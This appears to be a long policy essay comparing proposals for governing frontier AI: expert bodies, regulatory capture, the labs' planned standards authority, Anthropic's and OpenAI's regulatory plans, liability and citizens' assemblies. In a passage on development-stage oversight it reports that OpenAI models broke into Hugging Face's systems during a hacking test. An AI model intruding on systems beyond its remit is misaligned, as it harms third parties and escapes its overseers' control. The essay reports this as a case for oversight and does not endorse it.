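So a quiet decade is nearly as likely without the body as with it, and voters could learn almost nothing from one about whether the experts had done a good job. The body would have to earn its reputation through things people can check sooner, such as whether other laboratories can reproduce its results and how many harmless models it delays. Even that is hard at present. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, by former AI officials at the NSA and the US standards institute and a policy specialist,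 points out that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Models soon reach the top of the scale on many benchmarks, and testers often fail to report how uncertain their results are.

Majone also limits the case for delegation to policies that can leave nearly everyone better off. In his view, decisions that mainly take from some people and give to others belong to elected majorities, because no expert can tell the losers they are wrong to object. By this standard, experts should clearly write better hacking tests, but it is much less clear whether they should set risk thresholds.

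### Being right and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund argues that experts would not have a right to rule even if they chose better than anyone else. He accepts that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at finding them, but he denies that knowing better gives those people authority. He calls that inference the expert/boss fallacy. For example, a doctor may be right that a patient should stop smoking, but that does not give the doctor a right to search the patient's coat for cigarettes.

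Estlund holds that, broadly, a justification for political power must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view. Rule by the wise fails this test because reasonable people disagree about who the wise are. He thinks choosing them by their credentials doesn't help, because people with the same education may share biases that nobody has yet noticed and so nobody can correct for. This objection applies readily to a board of Turing Award winners. Most of them have spent their careers in computing, which probably affects how they weigh its benefits against its dangers.

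The objection has little force against experts who only write tests, since writing virology questions, for example, doesn't let them give anyone orders. It applies once failing the test has legal consequences for people who never accepted the testers' judgement, which would happen at the fourth step of Hassabis's plan.

Defenders of expert bodies can reply with Scharpf's point about central banks, that a legislature lends experts their authority and can take it back. A parliament that asks virologists to write laboratory safety rules still has the final say over those rules. ARI's *A Blueprint for Federal AI Governance* applies this principle to its proposed federal regulator by having the whole plan expire after nine years unless Congress renews it.

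An expiry date makes a regulator easier to end. Without one, Congress can abolish the regulator only by passing a new law, which the president can veto, so a minority can keep an unpopular regulator in place. If there is an expiry date, the same minority can end a popular regulator by not voting to renew it. Which mistake is worse depends on how much one trusts the regulator and how dangerous AI models are by then.

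Revocation also works only if legislators can tell when the experts have made bad decisions. That condition is hard to meet because, as the Council on Foreign Relations article notes, people who can test frontier models well increasingly work in the private sector. Congress would need its own technical advisers who worked for neither the standards body nor the labs.

### Capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. In the classic account, *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because it can protect them from competition. A few firms with a lot at stake will lobby hard for favourable rules, while millions of people who each lose a little will hardly notice. A captured AI body could therefore be too lenient with its members or too strict with non-members.

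FINRA's critics mostly accuse it of being too lenient. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly criticised it for favouring brokerages over investors. SLCG Economic Consulting found that in the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted", it labelled none, though SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises law firms in securities cases, so it may have an interest in finding bad brokers. Criticism from Brad Bennett, FINRA's former head of enforcement, is harder to dismiss. He considers the fines too low and has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay one now and then than to comply.

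All this happened even though FINRA already has the main safeguards Hassabis suggests. Public members outnumber industry members on its board, and a federal agency supervises it. Those safeguards may well have prevented something worse, but they have not satisfied its critics. The Council on Foreign Relations article also warns of "composition drift", in which public members acquire new conflicts of interest and the board gradually moves away from public priorities. Fixed terms and a ban on working for a developer soon after leaving the board would help, but the ban would also put off some of the few people qualified to serve.

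Relying on members for funding is a bigger problem in AI than in stockbroking. FINRA has about 3,000 member firms, so it can usually risk annoying one. If five AI labs shared the cost of a standards body equally, each would provide 20% of its budget, and a lab that threatened to leave would put about a fifth of the staff's jobs at risk. The article compares this to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took their fees from the companies whose bonds they rated. The comparison is not exact, because a bond issuer could switch to a more generous agency, whereas a lab would have only one standards body. But as long as membership is voluntary, a lab that dislikes its results can still leave.

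A compulsory levy, with the amount fixed by law, would remove most of that leverage. The Council on Foreign Relations article goes further by proposing to split the work in three. Only money from outside the industry would fund defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, companies would fund shared testing equipment and software, and evaluation would be separate from both. This is the best of the proposed safeguards against leniency, because firms could not use their funding to influence the standard they must meet. But somebody else would have to pay for setting that standard, and Congress now gives CAISI only $10 million a year.

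Smaller developers worry more about exclusion. *Behind the Curtain* points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. In October 2023, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of trying to capture the regulation of AI. Meta, which was then giving away its models, had its own interest in the matter.

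Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier partly addresses this, because a start-up that adapts an older model would have nothing to submit. But if the body failed to raise the qualifying benchmark scores as ordinary models improved, its rules would gradually cover small companies that no one had voted to regulate.

Open models would pose a separate problem even for an incorruptible regulator. Hassabis wants developers to work with the body to fix critical problems found after release. A company that runs its model on its own computers can do that, but one that has let thousands of people download its model cannot get the copies back, and those people can often remove the safeguards. A strict test for open models is therefore not in itself a sign of capture. It would be more suspicious if the body refused to publish its reasons or gave open-source developers no vote on the rules.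 Being able to appeal to a government agency would also help those developers, as it helped Alpine.

### The labs' own plan

For a while in July, the White House seemed likely to adopt something close to the Hassabis plan. Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a proposal for a standards body overseen by the SEC. The idea then stalled. 李 attributes this to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang (*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of reporting by The Information). The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

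OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were already discussing an AI standards body by early September, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September. Later that month the body had a tentative name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would operate without government oversight, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), and the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

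The authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting safety incidents, and accredit auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should also test models itself or how it would divide the work with CAISI. People under discussion for the top posts included the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser, though the group had not yet approached everyone on its list. Paul Christiano, a possible scientific adviser, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, a tie that conflict-of-interest rules would have to address.

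李 also reports that the first round of assessments would probably leave out Meta and many open-model developers, though the authority's standards could apply to them later if their models became capable enough. This could mean that three companies write the rules and their competitors join after the important choices have been made.

On 29 September the White House announced a separate voluntary agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI as signatories and describes a four-point plan centred on internal controls and independent audits. Trump's call for "self-policing" referred to this pact. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reports that he called it "morally binding"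 and predicted that the companies would police each other. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Juan Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomes it as a path towards self-regulation but notes that other questions about governing frontier AI remain open.

The body in the September plan would have weaker authority than the one Hassabis described, and the defenders' reply to Estlund does not cover it. No legislature would have given it power, so none could take that power back. This matters little while companies only apply its standards to themselves, since they need no mandate to be careful with their own products. It would matter a great deal if courts or regulators began to treat its certificate as proof that a model was safe, or if customers refused to buy from companies without one.

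The authority might not change what its own members do, either. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology says that outside testers cannot change a company's behaviour by themselves. Somebody also has to hear about a failed test and be able to insist on a fix. In early December, the companies' target date had not yet arrived. The September reports did not specify who would have to join or what would happen to a member whose model failed.

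## Whether a government agency should be able to block a release or only advise

Two of the three companies planning the new authority had already published proposals for a federal law, OpenAI on 2 June 2026 and Anthropic on 10 June. Both wanted elected government to set the rules for frontier models and outsiders to examine the models. But Anthropic proposed that the government should be able to block a dangerous release, while OpenAI proposed that the government should test the model and advise the company, which would then decide whether to release it.

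### Anthropic's plan

Until this year, Anthropic mainly campaigned for transparency laws such as California's SB 53. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why it changed its position. He argues that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules would probably have created a lot of paperwork and missed the real risks. Requiring disclosure was a way to learn more before writing such rules. He thinks the hacking ability of Anthropic's own model Claude Mythos Preview has now removed any doubt about the danger, and that biological risks may soon follow.

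Amodei wants the government to regulate frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft, requiring technical tests and audits and blocking or reversing the release of any model that falls short. The comparison is useful partly because the FAA has made mistakes. It had all the legal power it needed over the Boeing 737 MAX, but it relied heavily on Boeing to tell it when to use that power. Boeing employees did much of the certification work, and the agency grounded the plane only in March 2019, after a second crash had brought the deaths to 346.

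The law outlined for legislators in Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) would cover a company that trains models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and also either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The computing threshold is the same as Europe's and a tenth of California's. The financial test would exempt universities and most start-ups, but also a small lab that spent $300 million on a dangerous model and then gave it away.

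The framework focuses on four risks: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could make the other three worse. It would leave other harms, such as fraud against pensioners, to other laws.

Each covered developer would test its own models for these risks and publish a risk report at least every six months. It would have to engage an independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted report, use the developer's most capable models and ask questions. The evaluator would publish a review saying whether it agreed with the developer about the level of each risk. Anthropic suggests that the government rate evaluators and, in high-stakes cases, assign the best ones at random to keep developers from shopping for a lenient one. A government agency could eventually do the evaluating itself.

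A separate agency power would come into play if one of four things had gone wrong:

1. The developer has not completed and published the required reports or evaluation.
2. The evaluator was not qualified, or not disinterested enough.
3. The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
4. The developer's risk assessment or the independent evaluation found that its models, "as deployed", pose a significant risk of catastrophe even with their safeguards.

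The agency could then seek fines, a ban on releasing more covered models until the developer fixed the problem, or, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use.

Anthropic also lists ways to keep the agency from abusing this power. Congress could make it go to court for every remedy, perhaps with temporary orders when a catastrophe is imminent. Congress could allow it to act only on one of the four violations, and not on its own opinion of the risk. Congress could also require the agency to treat equally capable models alike, and let companies get a quick hearing before a judge if they thought it hadn't.

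In its framework, Anthropic offers the blocking powers and the limits on them as options to "mix and match", and says that legislators could begin with something lighter. Amodei's essay is firmer. Congress could choose only fines from Anthropic's list, but that would not create anything like the FAA.

The menu also doesn't define a "significant" risk in numbers, so if the agency may not use its own judgement, the evaluator's opinion becomes the threshold. Suppose one evaluator thinks a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an epidemic is significant and another sets the threshold at one in a hundred. The same model could be open to a ban under the first evaluator but not the second, even though no public official had chosen either threshold. Random assignment would stop the developer from picking the lenient evaluator, but the threshold would then depend on chance. Congress, or an agency following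 instructions from Congress, would have to set the threshold itself.

*Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (Axios, 2026) said the plan went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering in June, and predicted accusations that Anthropic was trying to lock in its dominance. Senators have since discussed a federal blocking power, and *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January. But on 1 December, *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) still described the reception outside Anthropic as chilly.

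### OpenAI's plan

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) begins with a principle that Anthropic would hardly dispute, that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules. OpenAI would make CAISI a permanent agency with proper funding. Once CAISI had the staff and skills, the most capable models would have to go through its evaluation before public release. (As SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) pointed out, the White House had just given the leading role to the NSA, and OpenAI preferred a civilian agency.)

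CAISI would test a model's abilities together with its safeguards and recommend improvements, but it could not approve or block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law for any reason, including a shortage of staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

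OpenAI's plan is stricter than Anthropic's in one respect, because it would require a government evaluation before a top model goes on sale. Under Anthropic's plan, an independent evaluator reviews the developer's latest risk report, which may be several months old, and nothing clearly requires an outside test of each new model before launch.

OpenAI gives two main reasons why an agency should not have the power to block releases. It wants several sources of expertise instead of "a single institutional gatekeeper". It also wants to protect iterative deployment, which means releasing a model in small steps and learning from how people use each one. If every step needed a permit, developers might combine their changes into larger, less familiar releases.

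Sam Altman made a broader argument in October, when *Politico* asked how OpenAI's view of regulation differed from Anthropic's. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the 'bad things'* that he said the world "should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits and people's agency. He would not give up those benefits to guarantee that there were no major hacks and no scams, but he thinks nobody should accept catastrophic risks.

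That exception weakens Altman's remark as a defence of OpenAI's plan. The remark is a good argument against a regulator that tries to prevent every scam, but Anthropic's regulator would deal only with catastrophes, and Altman agrees that those risks are unacceptable. He and Anthropic would still disagree about some large hacks. For an engineered epidemic, the remaining question is who should decide that a risk is catastrophic, and Altman's remark gives no reason to leave that decision to the company selling the model.

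The worry about a single gatekeeper is more serious. An official with the power to hold up dangerous models could also hold up a harmless one because it gives embarrassing answers about the president, or because its maker gave money to the other party. Anthropic would guard against this through courts and a rule of equal treatment, while OpenAI would not give CAISI the power to hold up releases.

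Giving CAISI only an advisory role would not stop the rest of the government from blocking releases. The Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models in June, and under OpenAI's plan it could do the same to a company that ignored CAISI's advice. Companies would then face blocks under laws written for other purposes, without the hearings and time limits that a dedicated law could include. So the advisory plan protects companies from censorship only if Congress also limits those laws.

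### Where the advisory plan is unfinished

Khan (2026) goes through OpenAI's plan provision by provision in a commentary, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan treats the plan as a serious proposal but concludes that Congress would have to add quite a lot to make it work.

"Severe risk" has no definition, although the duties to evaluate models, the whistleblower protections and the liability rules all depend on it. Such definitions can take years. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and four years later the definition of an incident that companies must report was still not settled.

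CAISI would also develop its measurements together with the companies it measures. Khan accepts that some collaboration is unavoidable because the labs have much of the expertise. But whoever writes the benchmark largely determines what counts as dangerous, so a neutral law could end up enforcing the industry's preferences in the government's name. Khan wants CAISI to publish its methods, have independent scientists validate them and keep final authorship. This matters under Anthropic's plan too, because an agency with the power to block releases would depend just as much on good tests.

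The missing procedure for changing standards is easier to fix. When a US agency changes a binding rule, it generally has to publish the proposal, invite comments and explain its decision. OpenAI wants institutions that update their standards quickly but does not mention this process. Khan thinks that without it, companies could not plan ahead and outsiders would have no regular chance to object when a standard moved in the companies' favour.

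Khan's strongest objection is to the deadline, because labs could release models without an evaluation when CAISI is too busy to keep up. Suppose five labs each submit four models a year, and CAISI can finish twelve evaluations. Eight of the twenty models could go on sale without one. A lab that expected a bad result might even submit its model in a busy month. OpenAI wants Congress to fund CAISI before giving it this job, which would help, but later Congresses could cut the budget and make the evaluation optional in practice without amending the law.

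Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when it runs late, instead of automatically permitting the release. That seems clearly better, as long as CAISI can't renew the extension indefinitely. If it could, it would have the power to block releases after all, without ever having to find that a model was dangerous.

OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. Khan warns that Congress can override a state law overnight, while good tests and qualified auditors will take years to develop, so for a time neither set of rules might work. Anthropic would let Congress override state laws only after enacting a federal system at least as strong as Anthropic's proposals, and only for the functions that system covers. OpenAI still kept to its approach after the June order. In July, *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) presented the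 state laws as steps towards a national standard.

### Liability as a substitute

If nobody can stop a release, preventing harm depends largely on the threat of a lawsuit. OpenAI says that companies should remain accountable for severe harms, without blanket protection from liability. This is attractive in principle because the developer knows more about its model than any official does, and a company that expects to pay for damage has a reason to prevent it. Liability works tolerably well for ordinary harms, such as a faulty product that loses customers money, and does not require anyone to predict them.

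It works much less well for catastrophes, because a company cannot pay out more than it has. Take an invented company worth $800 billion, and a model with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing an epidemic that costs $4 trillion. The expected damage is

0.001 × $4 trillion = $4 billion,

but the most the company can expect to pay is

0.001 × $800 billion = $0.8 billion.

Suppose better safeguards would cost $2 billion, remove the risk and save society $4 billion. They would be worth buying for society, but not for a company that considers only what lawsuits could cost it. Compulsory insurance could bring the company's incentives closer to society's, if insurers were willing to sell a large enough policy.

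Victims would also have to show that the model caused the harm. In the earlier example of fifty would-be attackers, the model made success ten times as likely, so about 90% of successful attacks would be due to it. That could satisfy a court that asks whether the model more likely than not caused the harm. But if a model made success only 1.5 times as likely, one successful attack in three would be due to it, and no victim could win on the statistics alone. Records of the attacker's conversations with the model might prove the connection, but there might be no records if the attacker had downloaded the model.

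Khan adds that Congress would have to say how careful a developer must be, who may sue, and whether following the federal rules counts as a defence. Even a perfect liability law would, in Khan's words, "not undo the event". It is better to combine liability with a power to block. Anthropic's framework does this, since a company that complied with the federal rules would get no immunity under state law.

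### Checking the company between launches

Both plans focus on the moment of release. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, thinks that is the wrong moment. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle*, Toner points out that companies have very strong reasons to launch fast, so any test or government approval required before release will come under pressure to finish quickly. A model can also do harm before release if someone inside the company misuses it or a foreign government steals it. Toner would have outsiders assess the most capable models inside each company regularly, perhaps every quarter, and would combine audits with legal liability.

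In the summer, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) stresses that this and similar incidents happened during research and testing, before the public could use the models. Even a perfect system for approving releases would not have prevented them.

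Both companies have since moved closer to Toner's position. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that in August OpenAI supported extending California's law to cover monitoring models during development. Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), committing Anthropic to give outside evaluators ongoing access like employees have. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. By November, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, and he wanted legislation to include them along with speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves.

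David Karpf, who writes about technology and politics, argues in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that the comparison with banks leaves out the serious government penalties without which bank supervisors would have no effect. Miranda Bogen's point about outside testers applies here too, and Anthropic could presumably withdraw the invitation. Toner's quarterly assessments would have the same weakness unless somebody could act on a bad one.

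In *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that private verifiers work under government supervision and that developers file confidential reports on how far they have automated their own research. If serious threats remained, the government could ask a court to halt a model's development or its use inside the company, as well as its release to customers.

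In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for a different kind of limit, on how capable superintelligent systems become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want the labs to agree on the limits and to require safeguards before each increase in capability. This is a much stronger restraint than anything in the June plan, but like the voluntary pact at the White House, it would leave the labs to police each other.

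### A warning five days before launch

Suppose a developer plans to launch a model on a Monday. On the Wednesday before, an evaluator reports that the model, with its safeguards on, would significantly help a biology graduate make a dangerous virus. The developer thinks the evaluator has made a mistake.

Under OpenAI's plan, the evaluator is CAISI, which might recommend stronger filters or a delay. The developer can either accept the advice or launch on Monday and publish the findings with its reasons for disagreeing. It might well wait for fear of bad publicity and lawsuits. The plan would also ban federal agencies from using models that have not had a recognised safety evaluation, but that ban would not apply here because CAISI has evaluated the model and the rule does not require the model to do well.

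Under Anthropic's plan the finding looks like the fourth violation, and what happens next depends on which options Congress has picked. If the agency can issue orders itself, it can stop the launch on Thursday and the developer can go to court. If the agency has to sue first, it needs a judge to act within five days. If Congress has allowed temporary orders for imminent catastrophes, the agency can stop the launch at once, and its order lapses after a set period unless a court upholds it. This last option fits the case best, because a few weeks' delay from a mistaken order would do less harm than a launch that could make the virus instructions permanently available.

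Amodei plainly wants the government to be able to block a release beforehand, but a bill that copied the framework word for word might not allow it, because the fourth violation concerns models "as deployed". That phrase may simply mean the version customers will get, with the safeguards included. But a company's lawyers could argue that on Wednesday nobody has deployed the model yet, so the agency has to wait until Monday. The agency would then be asking for limits on a model already in use, which Anthropic reserves for extreme cases, or for a ban on "further" models, which would not affect this one.

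Now suppose that on the Wednesday the evaluator has not finished. The early results are worrying, but the virologists need three more weeks.

Under OpenAI's design, the developer has to wait for the legal deadline if it falls after Monday but can launch if it has already passed, even though the only evidence so far suggests danger. Under Khan's alternative, CAISI would get its three weeks and then have to report.

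Under Anthropic's design, the agency could act if the evaluation was overdue or if the developer had given the evaluator too little time or access, without having to show that the model was dangerous. But if the next independent review was not due until March, the developer would have broken no rule, and the agency could not step in merely because it was worried. This limit would protect companies from a hostile official, but it would also prevent a sensible official from acting on such worries. Congress could close this gap by requiring an independent evaluation of every substantially more capable model before release, which would combine OpenAI's timing with Anthropic's enforcement.

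Toner's quarterly assessments might have avoided the emergency. The developer would probably have been using the model internally for some time before the launch, so an assessor could have found the problem in September, without having to argue with a sales team about a launch five days away.

### Whom voters could remove

Suppose the model launches on Monday and contributes to an epidemic two years later. Voters want to know who let it happen.

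Under OpenAI's plan, voters can easily see that the company's chief executive made the decision, and why, because the developer has to publish CAISI's findings and its own response. But they cannot remove the chief executive. They can vote against the members of Congress who gave CAISI no power to block a release, but that law might be years old, and many of the members who voted for it might have retired. They could also blame the president for a slow or underfunded CAISI, though the president could truthfully reply that CAISI had no power to stop the launch. OpenAI's principle that private companies should not make these decisions alone therefore applies to the rules in its plan, but not to the individual release.

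Anthropic's plan does better, but only in some cases. If the agency saw the evaluator's warning and did nothing, its head would be responsible, and so would the president if the agency answered to the White House. But if the evaluator had wrongly judged the risk insignificant, the agency could say that the law forbade it to use its own judgement, and voters would be left to blame a private evaluator they never chose. If a judge had refused the agency's request, they would be left to blame someone who holds office for life.

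The limits that reduce political favouritism therefore also make it harder to hold a politician responsible. But removing them would risk more favouritism, because Majone expected ministers who can be voted out to make exceptions before an election. The courts are worth keeping, since they can correct an abuse quickly and have to give reasons. The case for forbidding the agency to form its own view of the risk is weaker, because a court can review that view too, and without it a contractor makes the most important judgement.

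Congress could also make it harder for officials to avoid responsibility for doing nothing. The FRONTIER Act would make them justify blocking a release, but failing to block one can also do harm. A law could require a named official, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, to respond before the launch date to every warning of significant risk from an evaluator. The official would either seek an order to block the release or sign a statement explaining why not. The security details could stay secret temporarily, but the official's name and decision would be public.

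## The case for letting citizens chosen by lot decide

Under both companies' plans, most people would influence these decisions only by voting every few years for politicians, who might have handed the decisions to somebody else. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) proposes involving the public more directly, through a worldwide citizens' assembly on how fast the most capable AI systems should improve. Members of a citizens' assembly are chosen by lot to mirror a population, and they hear evidence, deliberate and reach conclusions. Hélène Landemore is a political theorist at Yale who helps design such assemblies, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister.

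### The September pledges and the stag hunt

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier labs signed an open letter on the speed of AI development. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, they asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. On 12 September, Amodei called for a slower pace and promised access for outside evaluators, but his promise did not set a particular speed. Within hours Altman agreed and made the same promise for OpenAI, and Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right."

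Landemore and Tang doubt that agreement among chief executives can stop the AI race. The labs fear falling behind each other, and so do the governments in Washington and Beijing. The two races are connected, because American labs and officials use the race with China as their main argument against binding rules at home.

Landemore and Tang compare both races to a stag hunt, a parable from Jean-Jacques Rousseau. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts. Any hunter could leave to catch a hare alone, a poor but certain meal, but the stag would then escape. All the hunters prefer the stag, so they leave only when they no longer trust the others to stay. In AI, the stag is progress slow enough to be made safe, and the hare is a temporary lead.

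Some invented numbers show why trust matters so much here. Suppose slowing down is worth 4 to a lab if its rival also slows down and 0 if the rival doesn't. Racing is worth 3 if the rival slows down and 2 if both race. If *p* is the chance that the rival slows down, then

- slowing down is worth 4*p*, and
- racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*).

Slowing down is better for a lab when *p*, the probability that its rival will slow down, is above 2/3. The lab will race if it thinks this probability is 50%, but slow down if it thinks it is 80%. A trustworthy report about the rival could therefore change the lab's behaviour without any threat of punishment.

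But this only works if the lab would rather slow down together with its rival than get ahead alone. If racing against a slower rival were worth 5 instead of 3, racing would be better at every value of *p*. This would be a prisoner's dilemma, and a lab that learned its rival had slowed down would be glad of it and keep racing. President Trump seemed to see AI this way in September, when he told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*).

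Landemore and Tang answer that a lead in AI is worth less than a shared slowdown if the lead might ruin everyone, including the leader. That is a good answer for somebody who already believes in the danger. A government that doesn't believe in it would need to be persuaded that a shared slowdown is worthwhile, which is harder than reassuring it that others will slow down too.

### Evaluators the labs choose

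According to Landemore and Tang, assurance requires verification and a witness that every party finds credible. The promised evaluators could provide some of the verification, but the labs would hire them, and they would judge each lab by thresholds that the lab had set. If Anthropic's evaluators report that a model is within Anthropic's limits, OpenAI learns little unless it also trusts those limits, and the Chinese government would have even less reason to be reassured.

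Even the verification is incomplete. In *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* (2026), Tang considers a lab that publishes a safety case, its argument that a model is safe to release, and invites auditors to check it. The auditors' software may be public, but outsiders cannot confirm that the auditors tested the same system the lab later released, or that the test transcript is complete. Makers of operating systems partly solve this problem with reproducible builds, which let others check a component against its hash, a short digital fingerprint.

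A citizens' assembly could decide what pace of AI development is acceptable and say publicly whether the labs were keeping to it. Its judgment could be credible because its members would be independent of both the labs and the national governments. The assembly could not do the technical work itself, which needs engineers.

In an interview with a Japanese broadcaster two days before the essay appeared, Tang said that safe and useful applications such as translation should keep accelerating, and that computing power meant for less understood systems should go to these safer areas instead (SayIt, *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary*, 2026).

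### Choosing the members, and what their verdict would do

Landemore and Tang want the assembly to represent humanity's diversity. If 1,000 members matched the world's population by country, about 175 would be Indian, 170 Chinese and 40 American.

Nobody has a list of everyone in the world to draw members from, so the organisers of the 2021 Global Assembly on climate first drew 100 locations by lot, with densely populated ones more likely to be chosen. Local organisations then found several candidates near each location, and a second lottery picked members who together resembled the world's population in traits such as age, gender and education.

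Drawing names at random does not make the members a random sample, because most people turn down the invitation. Suppose 30% of a population deeply distrusts AI companies, and 6% of these people accept, against 3% of everyone else. The distrustful would then make up

(0.30 × 0.06) / (0.30 × 0.06 + 0.70 × 0.03) ≈ 46%

of the volunteers. Balancing the group by age and education might not correct this at all. Organisers can ask volunteers about their attitudes to AI and balance for those too, but only for the attitudes they think to ask about.

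As for the verdict, Landemore and Tang rely on assurance and not coercion, and they deny that slowing down requires a single world authority. Landemore had described a related plan in August, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, which has three stages:

1. Within months, AI models consult huge numbers of people online and draft a statement of what the public wants AI to do and never do.
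2. People from around the world discuss and revise the draft with each other online, with AI systems as facilitators.
3. Local and national citizens' assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, feed into a global assembly that can ratify, amend or replace the earlier text. The United Nations would be the natural convener.

The resulting "constitution" would have about the same force as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. No court could enforce it, but governments and campaigners would cite it, and those who ignored it would lose some of their reputation. They might also lose access to joint safety research or to favourable terms for buying chips. Landemore admits that many signatories of the Declaration violate it daily.

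The Declaration took decades to become influential, which is too slow for a dispute about how quickly models should improve over the next year. A verdict on pace might take effect faster if the labs meant what they said in September, because they would mainly need a common limit to agree on. It would have much less effect on a lab that wanted to race.

### Why a random group might decide well

In *Democratic Reason* (2013), Landemore argues that a group's intelligence depends on both how clever its members are and how differently they think. Random selection preserves more of these differences than elections, which favour confident, well-connected people.

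Part of the argument is a piece of arithmetic from the social scientist Scott Page. If a group's answer is the average of its members' guesses, then

(group's error)² = average squared error of the members − variance of their guesses.

For example, three people guess that there are 20, 50 and 110 would-be bioterrorists in a year, and the true number is 50. The group's guess is their average, 60, which is off by 10, so its squared error is only 100. That equals the average of their individual squared errors, 1,500, minus the variance of their guesses, 1,400.

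Now suppose all three attend an alarming briefing that adds 450 to each guess. The variance is still 1,400, but their average guess is now 510. Differences between people cancel out only the mistakes that they don't all share.

Landemore also draws on a theorem by Page and the economist Lu Hong about solving problems instead of guessing numbers. Under certain conditions, a varied group of fairly able people does better than a group of the best individuals, because the best tend to think alike and get stuck in the same place. The mathematician Abigail Thompson has objected that the theorem shows very little about real groups. One of its conditions is that people recognise a better answer when someone suggests it. This seems plausible when a nurse points out that a sudden ban on a model would disrupt her hospital, but far less so when two virologists disagree about whether a laboratory test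 is valid.

Another argument for assemblies is that people who could die in an epidemic have a claim to help decide how large a chance of one to accept, even if they are not especially wise. In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) objects on these grounds to Altman's remark that the world should accept some bad things in return for AI's benefits, since nobody elected Altman to make that trade for other people.

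Elections and lotteries both give people a say, but a lottery also gives the people it selects time to concentrate on one question. They can spend several weekends on it, whereas a voter has to choose a candidate based on AI, taxes, schools and every other issue at once.

### Questions that suit an assembly

A more modest view is that assemblies should settle some questions about AI and stay out of others. DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* draws the line between what is possible, which experts can tell us, and what is desirable, which the public should deliberate about. (DemNext promotes citizens' assemblies for a living.)

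A citizens' assembly is well placed to say how much risk a society should accept for faster medical research, because the answer depends on what people value and isn't urgent. It would be poorly suited to investigating why a model broke into a company's network, which requires specialists working quickly. The details might also help a future attacker, so sharing them with a hundred members of the public could be dangerous.

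Emergency orders fall in between. An official may have to act within hours, but the people affected have an interest in how far the official can go. An assembly could set those limits beforehand, including what evidence justifies an order, how long it lasts and whether hospitals keep their access. In the earlier example, the evaluator's warning came five days before the launch, too late for an assembly to meet. But an assembly could have decided a year earlier that, after a written warning of that kind, an official may delay a launch once, by up to three weeks. It could also meet afterwards to judge whether the official had followed the rules.

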